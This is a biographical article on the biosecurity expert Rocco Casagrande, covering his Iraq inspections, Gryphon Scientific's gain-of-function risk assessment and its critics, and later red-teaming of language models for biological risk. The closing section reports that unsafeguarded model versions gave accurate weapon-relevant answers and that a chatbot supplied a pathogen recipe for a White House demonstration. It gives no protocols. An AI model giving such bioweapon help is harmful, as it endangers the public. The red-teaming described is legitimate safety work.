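# Rocco Casagrande: from weapons inspector to Gryphon Scientific and Deloitte

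## What was Casagrande trained in, and what did he do as a weapons inspector in Iraq?

Rocco Casagrande is an American biologist who has spent his career working on biological weapons and the risks of laboratory research. He earned a bachelor's degree in chemistry and biology from Cornell University and, in 2001, a doctorate in biology from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He then designed detectors for biological agents at Surface Logix, a Boston-area company, and ran the United Nations' biological analysis laboratory in Iraq from December 2002 to March 2003. According to his VideoLectures speaker biography, *Rocco Casagrande*, he later led the homeland security practice at the consulting firm Abt Associates and was a founder of Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy on biological risk. Gryphon began testing AI models in 2023. The professional services company Deloitte bought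 Gryphon in April 2024, and Casagrande joined Deloitte.

People in Casagrande's field distinguish biosafety from biosecurity. Biosafety means preventing dangerous organisms in laboratories from accidentally infecting people or escaping. Biosecurity means preventing the theft or deliberate misuse of organisms, equipment or biological knowledge. Biosecurity is hard in large part because the same equipment or knowledge can serve both peaceful and hostile ends, a problem known as dual use. Casagrande's job in Iraq dealt largely with this problem.

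### From yeast to weapons policy

Casagrande's doctoral thesis, *Protein degradation from the endoplasmic reticulum in yeast* (2001), is in cell biology, and little of his formal training concerned weapons. The endoplasmic reticulum is a compartment where a cell folds many of its new proteins. Some come out misshapen, and the cell moves most of those into the surrounding fluid, where a structure called the proteasome breaks them down. Casagrande studied the steps from recognizing a misshapen protein to preparing it for destruction.

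While still a student, Casagrande did research at Harvard Medical School on how viruses evade the immune system, and he belonged to a colloquium on chemical and biological weapons at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. In a policy paper from those years, *Biological Terrorism Targeted at Agriculture*, Casagrande (2000) argued that the US government had badly underestimated the threat of attacks on crops and livestock. Policymakers considered catastrophic bioterrorism high in consequence but low in probability. He did not dispute this for attacks on people, but he rated attacks on farming high on both. He argued that they faced lower technical barriers, and lower moral ones because nobody need die, and that a small outbreak could do great damage through trade. He cited a Canadian outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 1951 and 1952 that infected only 2,000 animals and cost $2 million to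 clean up, but led to embargoes on Canadian meat that cost farmers $2 billion, both in 1987 dollars. When he wrote the paper, the US Department of Agriculture had asked for $15.9 million for counterterrorism, of which the House of Representatives approved $2.9 million and the Senate $3.6 million.

The "high consequence" part of this is well supported, but the "high probability" part is less so, because it is based mostly on how easy an attack would be and the motives for one, and hardly at all on past attacks. The only possible case of bioterrorism against agriculture that he could cite was an alleged release of fruit flies in California in 1989.

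He recommended making the paperwork for obtaining agricultural pathogens as strict as it was for human ones. He also wanted laboratories to report every request to the Department of Agriculture, which could alert the FBI to suspicious ones. He wanted American teams to help control outbreaks abroad, reasoning that a rarer disease is harder for a terrorist to find. He thought surprise inspections would at least force a cheating state to work harder to disguise what it was doing. But he conceded, two years before becoming an inspector himself, that inspectors might find it impossible to tell whether a stock of agricultural pathogen was for offense or for peaceful use.

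### Detectors at Surface Logix

At Surface Logix, in Brighton, Massachusetts, Casagrande led a team of biologists and engineers that built and tested real-time detectors for biological agents. In the fall of 2001, five people in the United States died of inhalation anthrax after someone deliberately released spores. The next year, Casagrande contributed a sidebar on detection to Young and Collier's *Attacking Anthrax* (2002), a magazine article on new treatments, and in October he published a full-length article, *Technology against Terror*, in Scientific American (2002).

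He based his case for early detection on the incubation period. People who inhale an agent don't notice it and fall ill days later, at first with fever and nausea that a doctor could easily mistake for flu. Antibiotics can treat many of these diseases before symptoms appear, but some patients can't be saved after that. A warning is therefore most useful before hospitals see anything unusual. He opened with TopOff, a government exercise in May 2000 that simulated a plague attack on a Denver theater complex. One simulated week after the release, thousands of people were dead or dying and the antibiotics had run out.

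Air is full of harmless microbes, pollen and smoke, and this background is what defeats most detectors. To protect people passing briefly through a contaminated area, Casagrande estimated, a device would have to pick up two individual organisms in a liter of air. Particle counters and laser systems could spot a suspicious cloud but could not say what was in it. Surface Logix, working with a second Massachusetts company, Radiation Monitoring Devices, used magnets to do the sorting:

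1. An air sampler feeds whatever it collects into a solution of microscopic magnetic beads. Each bead carries fluorescent antibodies that bind to one particular microbe.
2. The solution runs down a channel about as wide as a human hair, next to a stream of clean liquid. The two streams flow side by side without mixing.
3. Just before the channel forks, a magnet pulls the beads, along with anything stuck to them, across into the clean stream.
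4. The clean stream flows on to a sensor that looks for fluorescence, while the smoke and the harmless microbes go down the other branch.

The machine could take in samples constantly and analyze them in real time. DNA-based devices needed about half an hour to produce a result, which was too slow to get people out of the way of a cloud.

He acknowledged that no detector available in 2002 could both distinguish harmful organisms from benign ones and monitor its surroundings continuously, so his own machine was not yet a finished product. Detectors cost too much and needed too much upkeep to put on every street corner, so officials would have to choose a few places, such as the Capitol and the Pentagon. A device that samples once an hour can miss a cloud that passes in minutes. He criticized the DNA systems because their users had to guess beforehand which pathogen an attacker would choose,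 but the same criticism seems to apply to beads whose antibodies fit a single microbe. He added that an attacker with an engineered organism could fool even the best of these systems. He also called a mass-casualty biological attack "unlikely" and noted that no country or terrorist group had yet killed thousands of people this way.

According to the biographical note under the article, he had already consulted for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's office for countering weapons of mass destruction. He also belonged to the Controlling Dangerous Pathogens Group at the University of Maryland and was on the roster of inspectors for UNMOVIC, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission. UNMOVIC sent him to Baghdad within about two months.

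### Why inspectors went back to Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq agreed to give up its weapons of mass destruction. Squassoni (2003) describes in *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, how a first UN inspectorate, UNSCOM, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out several thousand inspections from 1991 to 1998, while Iraqi officials stalled the inspectors, bugged their hotels and lied about what the country had. Iraq admitted to an offensive biological weapons program only in 1995. The inspectors left in December 1998, on the eve of American and British air strikes, and nobody replaced them for four years.

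The attacks of September 11, 2001 changed how the U.S. government saw that gap. President George W. Bush took the matter to the United Nations in September 2002, and Congress authorized the use of force in October. On November 8, the Security Council passed Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to disarm. Inspections began on November 27, with the IAEA handling nuclear weapons and UNMOVIC, under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, handling biological and chemical weapons and missiles.

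UNMOVIC had stronger powers than UNSCOM. Its teams could enter any site immediately, including the presidential compounds that Iraq had kept UNSCOM out of, and could freeze a site so that nobody moved anything. The UN required the inspectors to be its own employees, to make them more objective. Critics thought this would put off the best experts, who would not give up a senior job for a few months' work. According to Pearce's *HANAA to aid weapons inspectors*, the UN had 220 people on its list, most of them scientists, and about a hundred were to be in Iraq by the end of the year. Some of their equipment came from the field covered in Casagrande's magazine article, including a handheld device for analyzing DNA on the spot.

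### Inside an inspection

Casagrande became chief of UNMOVIC's Biological Analysis Lab in December 2002, less than two years after finishing his doctorate. According to VideoLectures, he took part in more than 50 inspections. UNMOVIC and the IAEA together carried out more than 750, at 550 sites. He also wrote up findings and sent them to the Security Council in New York every day.

The best account of the work is the talk Casagrande gave at MIT just after coming home, which MIT News covered in *Proof of Iraqi weapons still elusive, U.N. inspector says*. A typical inspection took between one and six hours. The team interviewed the people who ran the site and made a rigorous inventory of its activities, equipment and reagents. Detection combined laboratory analysis of microscopic samples with ordinary police work, such as feeling whether the paper shredder was warm or checking whether anyone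 had recently used the autoclaves, the steam ovens that sterilize laboratory equipment.

Most of the sites looked civilian. UN News' *UN germ warfare experts probe food-processing facilities in Iraq* lists the sites two biological teams visited on one day in February 2003: two food-processing plants, a university biology department and a center for tuberculosis and respiratory disease. All four have legitimate uses for equipment that a weapons program would want.

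Casagrande gave the example of a brewery, which grows microorganisms in quantity and could make "both beer and anthrax." The inspectors asked whether it really made beer, whether the Iraqis had documented any dual-use equipment, and whether the equipment was set up the way a brewer would do it. Above all, they asked whether the brewery had the capacity to take part in a weapons program. An honest brewery could pass the first three checks and still have that capacity.

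The same was true outside Iraq. Primmerman, writing for MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, listed food plants and "even microbreweries" among the places where one can find the equipment for making biological agents. In *Annotation for Germ Gambits*, her notes to a history of the Iraqi inspections, Smithson quotes the political scientist Marie Isabelle Chevrier, who wrote that nearly any agent can exist in quantities that fit both a peaceful and a hostile purpose, and that within that range a judgment of the owner's intent "is inescapable." Inspectors could not settle intent from an inventory, so they had to infer it, and in Iraq they were dealing with a government that had a long record of lying to them.

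### The MIT talk

Casagrande spoke at MIT on Friday, March 14, 2003. He no longer worked for the UN and stressed that he did not represent its views. Four days later the UN withdrew its inspectors, and on March 19 American and British forces attacked.

Casagrande credited Iraq with giving inspectors access. In 1995, he said, it had been "the land of a million locks", but in 2002 the teams got in immediately. He was still bothered that several tons of growth media, the nutrients on which laboratories raise bacteria, were missing, and that the amount of biological agent Iraq said it had made in the past did not match what its plants could have produced.

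The two discrepancies did not prove that Iraq had weapons, but no inspection could rule them out. Casagrande compared the task to proving that unicorns don't exist, which is easy in a lecture room and much harder in California, "where the trees hide everything and the Californians won't talk." When asked, in effect, whether Iraq might have destroyed everything, he said he wanted "a robust paper trail" and that such a decision would not fit the country's past behavior.

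Blix's official position was close to this. He had told the Security Council that the unresolved issues neither showed that weapons remained nor ruled it out. Inspectors could be more confident about nuclear weapons than about biological ones. In SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors proved to be a fatal mistake*, a former IAEA inspector recalls that by early 2003 the agency knew "at a very high level of confidence" that Iraq had no nuclear weapons effort.

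Casagrande still thought the inspections were worthwhile. He argued that the inspectors' presence contained and inhibited Saddam Hussein's programs and deterred other governments that might be planning biological weapons.

### What turned up after the war

The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, concluded that the country had essentially lost its capability in weapons of mass destruction in 1991, though Saddam hoped to rebuild some of it once sanctions ended. Most of what Casagrande had said can be checked against *Biological Warfare*, a volume of the group's 2004 report.

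His doubt that Iraq had destroyed its weapons held up worst. The Group judged that Iraq appeared to have destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and had probably destroyed its remaining bulk agent as well. It found no direct evidence of plans for a new program after 1996. Iraqi leaders had decided in 1991 not to admit to the program, so they ordered their staff to erase all evidence of it, including the weapons. That left no paper trail to show the weapons were gone, and Iraq kept lying to the UN about the program until the war. The reasoning from past behavior failed because, from outside, this looked just like a government hiding weapons it still had.

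He was partly right even here. One Iraqi official had kept some seed stocks, the small cultures from which a producer could grow more, until the Group recovered them in 2003. The records he asked for never appeared. Although the investigators could go anywhere in the country and question the program's former staff, they still lacked the evidence to document complete destruction, and they could not rule out that the fragments of up to 25 bombs lay undiscovered.

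The two discrepancies turned out to be real, according to a former worker in the program. He told the Group that Iraq had made much more anthrax before the 1991 war than it ever declared, and that about 550 kilograms of the growth medium it had reported as "lost" had gone into the undeclared production. This is one man's word, and it covers only part of the missing tons. If he is right, Casagrande had found a real falsehood in Iraq's accounts, but it was about 1990 and didn't show what Iraq still held in 2003.

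The Group's findings on dual use supported him almost completely. After 1996 Iraq kept civilian plants and equipment that it could readily have converted to make weapons, and it could have restarted an elementary program within weeks or months of deciding to. The Group found no sign that it had decided to do so. Two trailers captured in 2003 looked to some people like mobile germ factories, but the Group judged that their makers had almost certainly built them only to generate hydrogen.

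The evidence on deterrence is more mixed. UN monitoring up to the end of 1998 had made secret use of dual-use plants "complicated and risk laden", and the Group thought that Baghdad dropped its program in late 1995 because discovery would have ruined its chances of getting sanctions lifted. Both findings support Casagrande's view. But the Group also found no new program during the four years when inspectors were gone, so inspections cannot be the whole explanation. Sanctions and a crumbling industrial base must also have contributed. An investigation of Iraq could hardly show whether inspections deter other countries.

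The Group also found that Iraq's security services had run a series of undeclared laboratories in the Baghdad area, which neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC had known about. Until the mid-1990s, the services' intelligence branch had worked on poisons for assassination and had tested them on people, who died. The Group found no evidence linking those tests to military weapons.

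## What did Gryphon Scientific do, and how did it become a government adviser on biological risk?

Casagrande left the UN in March 2003 and worked at Abt Associates before Gryphon Scientific began in 2005. The VideoLectures biography describes Abt as one of the country's largest public policy research and consulting firms. It doesn't date his job there, so it is unclear whether he held it for the whole period.

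It is also unclear whether he founded Gryphon alone. VideoLectures calls him "a founder", which suggests there were others, while Deloitte's announcement of the sale calls him its founder. A business directory's *Company Profile*, last edited in 2015, lists him as managing director and Lauren Bell and Joan Mullen as managing partners, but does not list the firm's founders. An undated contractor listing, GovCon in Box's *Gryphon Scientific, LLC*, describes the business as woman-owned, but this refers to its ownership at some later point and doesn't establish who founded it in 2005. None of these sources names a co-founder.

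The directory listed Gryphon Scientific with 25 to 49 employees, $2.5 million to $5 million in annual revenue and an office in Takoma Park, Maryland, just outside Washington. The firm said on its careers page that it relied mainly on published literature, interviews and its staff's experience in laboratories, policy offices and the field. Some of the staff had sampled derelict chemical and biological munitions, and some had tested material from the 2001 anthrax attacks.

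### The first ten years

Gryphon's product was the systematic assessment of risks and benefits, and it sold this to government agencies facing quite different problems. When Casagrande introduced the firm to a federal advisory board in May 2015, in slides titled *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2015), he listed four earlier projects as its credentials:

- Gryphon and another contractor, Signature Science, had assessed the risks of putting a federal laboratory for dangerous animal diseases, the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF), at its chosen site in Kansas. The government published an updated assessment in 2012.
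- It had supported the drafting of federal guidance for companies that make synthetic DNA to order.
- It had evaluated what the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's reserve of emergency medical supplies, should contain.
- It had worked out which patients to treat first after a nuclear attack.

The first two dealt with livestock disease and dual use, the same hazards as Casagrande's earlier work. The other two had little to do with laboratories but, as with the rest, an agency had to choose between options when nobody had good data on how often the bad outcome would happen.

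### The gain-of-function assessment

Gryphon's best-known project concerned gain-of-function research, experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger traits in order to study it. Supporters say this work helps with vaccines and spotting dangerous strains early. Opponents fear that an altered virus could escape or that someone could misuse the published methods. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on research that could be misused, to recommend a policy.

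The National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired Gryphon in March 2015 to supply the evidence. The contract was worth $1.1 million, and the draft Gryphon released that December ran to 1,001 pages, according to *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, a report from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP. The final report followed in April 2016. Casagrande was the study's principal investigator, leading 14 Gryphon staff and eight people from two subcontractors, Signature Science and his old employer, Abt Associates. NIH commissioned an independent study, but it also funds gain-of-function research. Kenneth Berns, an NSABB member, acknowledged at the board's January 2016 meeting that this gave the agency a vested interest in the research continuing.

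The assessment had three parts. The first, on biosafety, quantified the risks from accidents and natural disasters. The second, on biosecurity, covered hostile acts against a laboratory and the misuse of published results, and was only partly numerical. The third compared the benefits of gain-of-function experiments with those of other ways to answer the same questions, and contained no numbers. For this part, Casagrande said, the team had contacted every author who had argued either side of the debate.

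In the slides he presented that January, also titled *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016), Casagrande defined biosafety risk as a product:

*risk = probability of an infection outside containment × probability that the outbreak escapes local control × consequences of a global outbreak*

The team modeled each factor separately. For the first, they drew fault trees, diagrams showing which combinations of slips and equipment failures could cause an infection. For the second, they used a branching process, which simulates each infected person passing the virus to a random number of others, so that many chains of infection die out by chance and a few grow large. For the third, they used standard epidemic models that move people from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered. Where the literature had no figures, the team interviewed laboratory workers about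 how often they did particular procedures, and ran the model many times over the range of answers.

The results were mostly relative risks, expressed as multiples of the risk of a baseline activity rather than as expected numbers of accidents or deaths. Nobody knew how often a researcher drops a tube, but the rate is presumably the same whichever virus is inside. Because that rate is a factor in both risks, dividing one by the other cancels much of the uncertainty.

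One table gives the model's estimates of the relative chance of a laboratory-acquired infection for each kind of virus, with seasonal influenza set at 1. Researchers handle seasonal influenza at biosafety level 2, on a scale where 4 is the strictest. Pandemic influenza scores 0.10, with a probable range of 0.07 to 0.15, because researchers handle it at level 3, with stricter precautions. The table covers only the first factor, the chance of infection. Work with pandemic strains could cause a tenth as many infections and still carry far more total risk if each infection were much more likely to lead to a pandemic.

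The other two factors are multiplied in the same way. In another set of slides, presented at a National Academies meeting in February 2016, Casagrande considered a modified strain of seasonal influenza that was two to three times as likely as the original to escape local control and could cause ten times as many deaths worldwide, making the risk 20 to 30 times as high. He then admitted that he couldn't say what to do with such a number, because nobody had agreed on how much risk was acceptable.

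The team concluded that only a small minority of accidents, even with the most contagious influenza viruses, would start a local outbreak, and that only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. It found that most modifications left a virus less dangerous than the worst natural strain, but a few combinations of traits could produce one more dangerous than any strain yet found in nature. The team also thought that some gain-of-function work had benefits no alternative could match, notably for seasonal influenza vaccines.

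The biosecurity result was less expected because the debate until then had been mostly about accidents. Laboratories watch their staff for illness and isolate anyone exposed, but a deliberate release could infect members of the public without anyone knowing. One such event every 50 to 200 years would therefore pose as much risk as all accidents combined. Casagrande concluded from how often thefts and similar incidents had already happened that biosecurity deserved as much consideration as biosafety. The 50-to-200-year figure is rough because it depends on a historical rate of laboratory infections that he considered poorly known.

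### Klotz's arithmetic

Lynn Klotz, a senior science fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, had less than a month to read the draft and confined himself to the biosafety chapter. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015), he objected above all to how Gryphon had expressed absolute risk. The team had included a rough estimate that influenza work across 100 laboratories might trigger a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz thought that such "return periods" make an activity sound safe because they leave out how many people would die. He put the deaths back in, using mostly Gryphon's own numbers, for a laboratory working on bird flu that scientists had adapted to spread through the air between mammals:

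1. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years, so it supposed that three had gone unnoticed. Three in 2,000 laboratory-years is a chance of 0.0015 a year for one laboratory.
2. Klotz assumed that the laboratory would take the precautions used for SARS, which scores 0.03 in Gryphon's table. That lowers the chance to 0.000045.
3. Gryphon put the chance that an infection starts a local outbreak at about 2%, and the chance that the outbreak becomes a pandemic at about 20%. Together these make 0.4%, which brings the yearly chance of a pandemic to about one in 5.6 million.
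4. A pandemic that infected a quarter of the world and killed 5% of those infected would kill about 91 million people.

The product is 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory per year. Klotz pointed out that no board overseeing human-subjects research would approve a project with that toll, and he called for a ban on making and studying live strains of this kind.

He thought the true figure might be 50 times higher. He argued that an infected researcher can start a pandemic directly, so the separate 2% step was unnecessary. That objection seems weaker than the rest. According to Gryphon's own slides, most influenza cases in the community infect at least one other person, so the low figure must come largely from monitoring and isolating laboratory staff. The disagreement therefore depends on how well those measures work, and neither side had much data on that.

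Klotz also complained that the chapter often gave no source for its data and ignored a federal compilation of accidents with other dangerous pathogens. He argued that infections in influenza laboratories could easily be mistaken for ordinary flu. He also thought Gryphon had been too quick to assume that quarantine would contain a SARS-like virus, citing the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Four years later a different coronavirus spread worldwide despite quarantines, although it spreads before symptoms appear, which makes it much harder to contain than SARS.

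Klotz's total is sensitive to its assumptions. Replacing the SARS score in the second step with the table's score for pandemic influenza raises the 16 deaths to about 55. Gryphon's guess at unnoticed infections ranged from zero to ten, and that range alone moves the total from zero to about 55. But Klotz's argument doesn't need an exact total. A one-in-five-million chance isn't reassuring until it is multiplied by the harm, and Gryphon reported return periods and left that step to the reader.

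A week later NSABB discussed the draft. According to the minutes of NSABB (2016), the board's working group found the assessment generally "thorough and rigorous" but complained that it stated risks and benefits in terms that were hard to compare. Outside experts criticized it for opposing reasons. Tom Inglesby of the UPMC Center for Health Security said it overstated the benefits and mostly reflected the opinions of people who favored the research. Ron Fouchier, whose experiments had helped start the controversy, said it ignored the extra precautions in laboratories like his. David Relman of Stanford objected that it assumed laboratories around the world would follow American standards.

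Casagrande told the board that the absolute estimates were the weakest part of the work and that nobody should base policy on them. His colleague Corey Meyer conceded that Inglesby had a point about the benefits, because few researchers who used only alternative methods had agreed to an interview.

Several critics also disliked the draft's use of the 1918 influenza virus as its main benchmark, because almost anything looks tolerable by comparison. Casagrande said in February that the choice had seemed reasonable because hardly anyone was proposing to stop work on the natural 1918 strain. He promised more comparisons in the final version. The team had also recalculated the risks to account for immunity from the 2009 pandemic, and the 1918 strain was no longer the riskiest natural one. By then he thought any single strain was an arbitrary benchmark. He wanted the government to set a maximum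 tolerable risk for each level of containment and apply it to both natural and modified pathogens.

### The missing data

The assessment's main weakness was that it did not provide the absolute measure of risk NIH had asked for. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), Casagrande and a colleague, Ryan Ritterson, explained that they couldn't supply one because the necessary data did not exist. The United States had no complete record of accidents in high-containment laboratories and did not know how many such laboratories were operating.

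The largest gap concerned human error, which the team had found to be the dominant source of risk. They reasoned that most routes to an infection begin with a person's mistake, such as a spill or a needlestick. People also fail more often than machines. The team estimated that a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to the alarm for a broken exhaust fan than the fan was to break down. Finally, a worker who panics or keeps quiet after an exposure can turn a contained accident into an outbreak.

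Yet they had found only one set of error rates measured in biological laboratories, on animal bites. For everything else they used rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. The claim that human error dominates is plausible, but it also depends on those rates, so human error's exact share is as uncertain as they are.

They criticized earlier assessments "done by others" for ignoring human error or giving every kind of mistake the same rate. They cited the 2012 update for NBAF as an example of the second fault. In 2015, Casagrande had listed assessments for NBAF among Gryphon's completed work. Signature Science may have handled the part they criticized, but if it didn't, they were criticizing their own project.

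They modeled their proposed reform on aviation. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people, weeks after a United flight had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a system for reporting errors, however minor, without blame, and by 2017 the accident rate had fallen to about a third of its level in the early 1970s. Ritterson and Casagrande described this only as a correlation. Aircraft and training also improved over those decades, so reporting can't account for all of the decline.

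They asked for a national system of the same kind that would include near misses, and for about $5 million a year for research on laboratory accidents, or 0.1% of the budget of the NIH institute for infectious diseases. The government was already spending nearly $1 billion a year on transport safety agencies and more than that on nuclear and chemical safety agencies. A firm like Gryphon might well have won some of the new money, but the sum is so small by comparison that this possible financial interest hardly weakens the case.

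### Later projects

In a 2019 white paper, summarized in Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*, Casagrande raised his request to $10 million a year and proposed housing the research at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. The same year, Gryphon researchers estimated that a new biotechnology now takes less than four and a half years to come within reach of people with fairly little skill or money. In 2022, the firm called for a single national agency to manage biological risk, in place of a patchwork of federal, state and local rules.

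During the COVID-19 pandemic, the occupational safety institute hired Gryphon to track research on protecting workers. According to Deloitte, the team screened nearly 200,000 titles and summarized more than 2,600 publications between June 2020 and October 2021. Gryphon also built a tool for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency to predict how the virus would spread between countries, and wrote training materials for first responders.

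In another study, funded by Open Philanthropy, Casagrande and his colleagues estimated that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in private companies and nonprofits, which face less oversight than universities or government laboratories. From 2023, Gryphon also tested AI models for biological risk.

### What the government took up

NSABB adopted part of Gryphon's assessment in 2016. It concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies carried risks large enough to need extra oversight, which fits Gryphon's finding that a few combinations of traits accounted for most of the danger. It also recommended a database of accidents and near misses, which Ritterson and Casagrande say was prompted "by us and others." The White House guidance of January 2017 left the database out. Later that year the Department of Health and Human Services set up a special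 review for proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens.

The rules have changed repeatedly since. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office, describes a broader policy in May 2024, an executive order in May 2025 to revise or replace it, and an NIH suspension of funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function projects that June. GAO had called for a single federal body to assess the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including private ones. As of December 2025, the government had not created one.

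In July 2026 the Trump administration issued a policy ending federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, and a government board would review doubtful proposals, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would hamper the response to outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who favor tighter rules feared the vague wording would cause confusion.

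The new policy is quite far from what Casagrande had recommended. In 2016 he asked whether it made sense to stop funding work on new strains while still funding work on natural ones that posed a greater pandemic risk. The policy singles out modification, and it leaves privately funded research, Gryphon's missing quarter, to a working group that will "explore" further measures.

The request for incident reporting has made somewhat more progress. In August 2026 NIH (2026) published a draft biosafety policy that would require institutions to report every incident at the two highest containment levels, including potential exposures, and any suspected laboratory-acquired infection. The comment period closed on October 19. The policy would bind only institutions that receive NIH support, so it would not produce the national record that Ritterson and Casagrande wanted. They said laboratories were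 reluctant to share incident reports partly because they feared how outsiders would use them, and under the current rules anyone can obtain the reports through a freedom of information request.

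## How did he come to test AI models for biological risk, and what did he report?

A large language model (LLM), such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. These models learn a great deal from published biology, and much of that knowledge is dual use. Developers look for dangerous abilities by red-teaming, which means probing a system as an adversary would.

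Anthropic believed that red-teaming for biological risk needed people with decades of experience in the field. It approached Gryphon, which began work in February 2023 and also worked with other developers. Casagrande described the results in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), which he prepared for Senator Chuck Schumer's December 6 forum on AI risk.

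### Several dozen questions

In July 2023 Anthropic announced in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours over six months testing its model. Anthropic didn't name the experts, but Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) identified their firm as Gryphon. They used a private version of Claude without the monitoring and enforcement tools on the public version. Their results therefore show what the model could provide without those safeguards, which is more than an ordinary user could have got from it.

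Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge a person would need at each stage of making and using a biological weapon. An LLM can give different answers to the same question, so they asked the models every question at least ten times.

Casagrande reported that the models could give useful, accurate and detailed information at every stage. They often made mistakes or invented answers, but they got almost every question right at least some of the time, and a few critical ones right nearly always. A colleague who had done postdoctoral research on a dangerous virus judged that the models could troubleshoot common problems in that work about as well as a postdoc.

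Being right "at least sometimes" is of limited use to someone who can't tell which answers are right. Anthropic pointed out that doing harm usually requires combining many accurate pieces of information. If a plan has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan will be right only about 11% of the time. At 98% per step, it will be right about 82% of the time. Fairly small gains in reliability can therefore make a large difference, so it mattered how fast the models were improving.

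To find out, Gryphon and the developers tested versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier, using more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times. The earlier versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the errors would probably become rarer in the next generation. If his team had done the study a year earlier, he wrote, it would probably have judged the risk to be low. A year after the study, "models that could truly aid misuse might already be available." He was extrapolating from a short period of progress and assuming that a model that answers questions well would really help an attacker.

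Gryphon also held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts to work out what else Anthropic should train its models not to help with. Casagrande worried that developers would think only of weapons aimed at people. The experts' scenarios included damage to ecosystems and to the biotechnology economy. Casagrande had similarly drawn attention to crops and livestock in his 2000 paper.

He wrote that he was "surprised and dismayed" by how capable the models were, though cheered by the attention leading companies were paying to the problem. Anthropic drew a somewhat calmer conclusion from the 2023 testing. It thought the effects were "likely small today" but expected serious risk in two to three years if nobody took precautions. It also found that changing the training and filtering the model's answers reduced harmful output.

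### The box at the White House

Casagrande had already taken the findings to the government. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) opens with him entering the White House grounds in spring 2023 with a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. The box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that, if assembled correctly, could have started a pandemic. A chatbot had given him the recipe. The blogger Chemjobber (2024), in *Biological weapons from AI?*, quoted more of Bloomberg's account, in which the chatbot is Claude. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, had bought the synthetic DNA for one of the pathogens Claude suggested, and Anthropic had left Casagrande free to brief officials.

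The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) gives a different account. In it, Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help assembling a pathogen, put the unassembled pieces into test tubes and packed them in a box, which an unnamed colleague took to a White House meeting.

These appear to be the same event. In both accounts, Esvelt supplied the material and someone else carried it in a box to a White House briefing. The dates also fit, since Bloomberg places the demonstration in spring 2023 and the Times, writing in April 2026, places it in 2023, "nearly three years ago". The accounts conflict over who prompted the chatbot and which chatbot it was. Both could be partly right if Casagrande's team got the name of the pathogen from Claude and Esvelt got the instructions from ChatGPT, but neither article says so.

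Chemjobber wrote that Casagrande "may as well have brought a raw steak". This is unfair, since viral DNA is much closer to a virus than steak is. But as Bloomberg acknowledged, making the contents of the tubes infectious would have taken skilled laboratory work, which the demonstration left out. Esvelt was also an expert who could presumably have found the same information without a chatbot. The box showed that the materials were easy to buy, which is alarming in itself, but not how much the AI had added.

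### Two attempts to measure uplift

Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with an AI model than with other sources such as web search. Red-teaming alone can't measure it, because a model's accurate answer may also be easy to find online. Casagrande called it "a major shortcoming" of the work that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison to establish how much LLMs would help a malicious person.

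The research organization RAND had run a small study with Gryphon's help. In his Senate statement, Casagrande said that groups with an LLM had planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" than groups without one, but that the groups did not differ significantly on the scientific side. He called the finding preliminary because there were so few teams.

RAND published the final results in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. The researchers compared 12 teams of three people who played attackers and wrote a plan on paper. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two LLMs. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. Eight judges, half of them experts in biology and half in security, scored the plans from 1 to 9. The researchers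 then took the square root of the product of the biological and operational scores, so a plan had to be sound on both counts to do well.

| Average score | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Operations | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Combined | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

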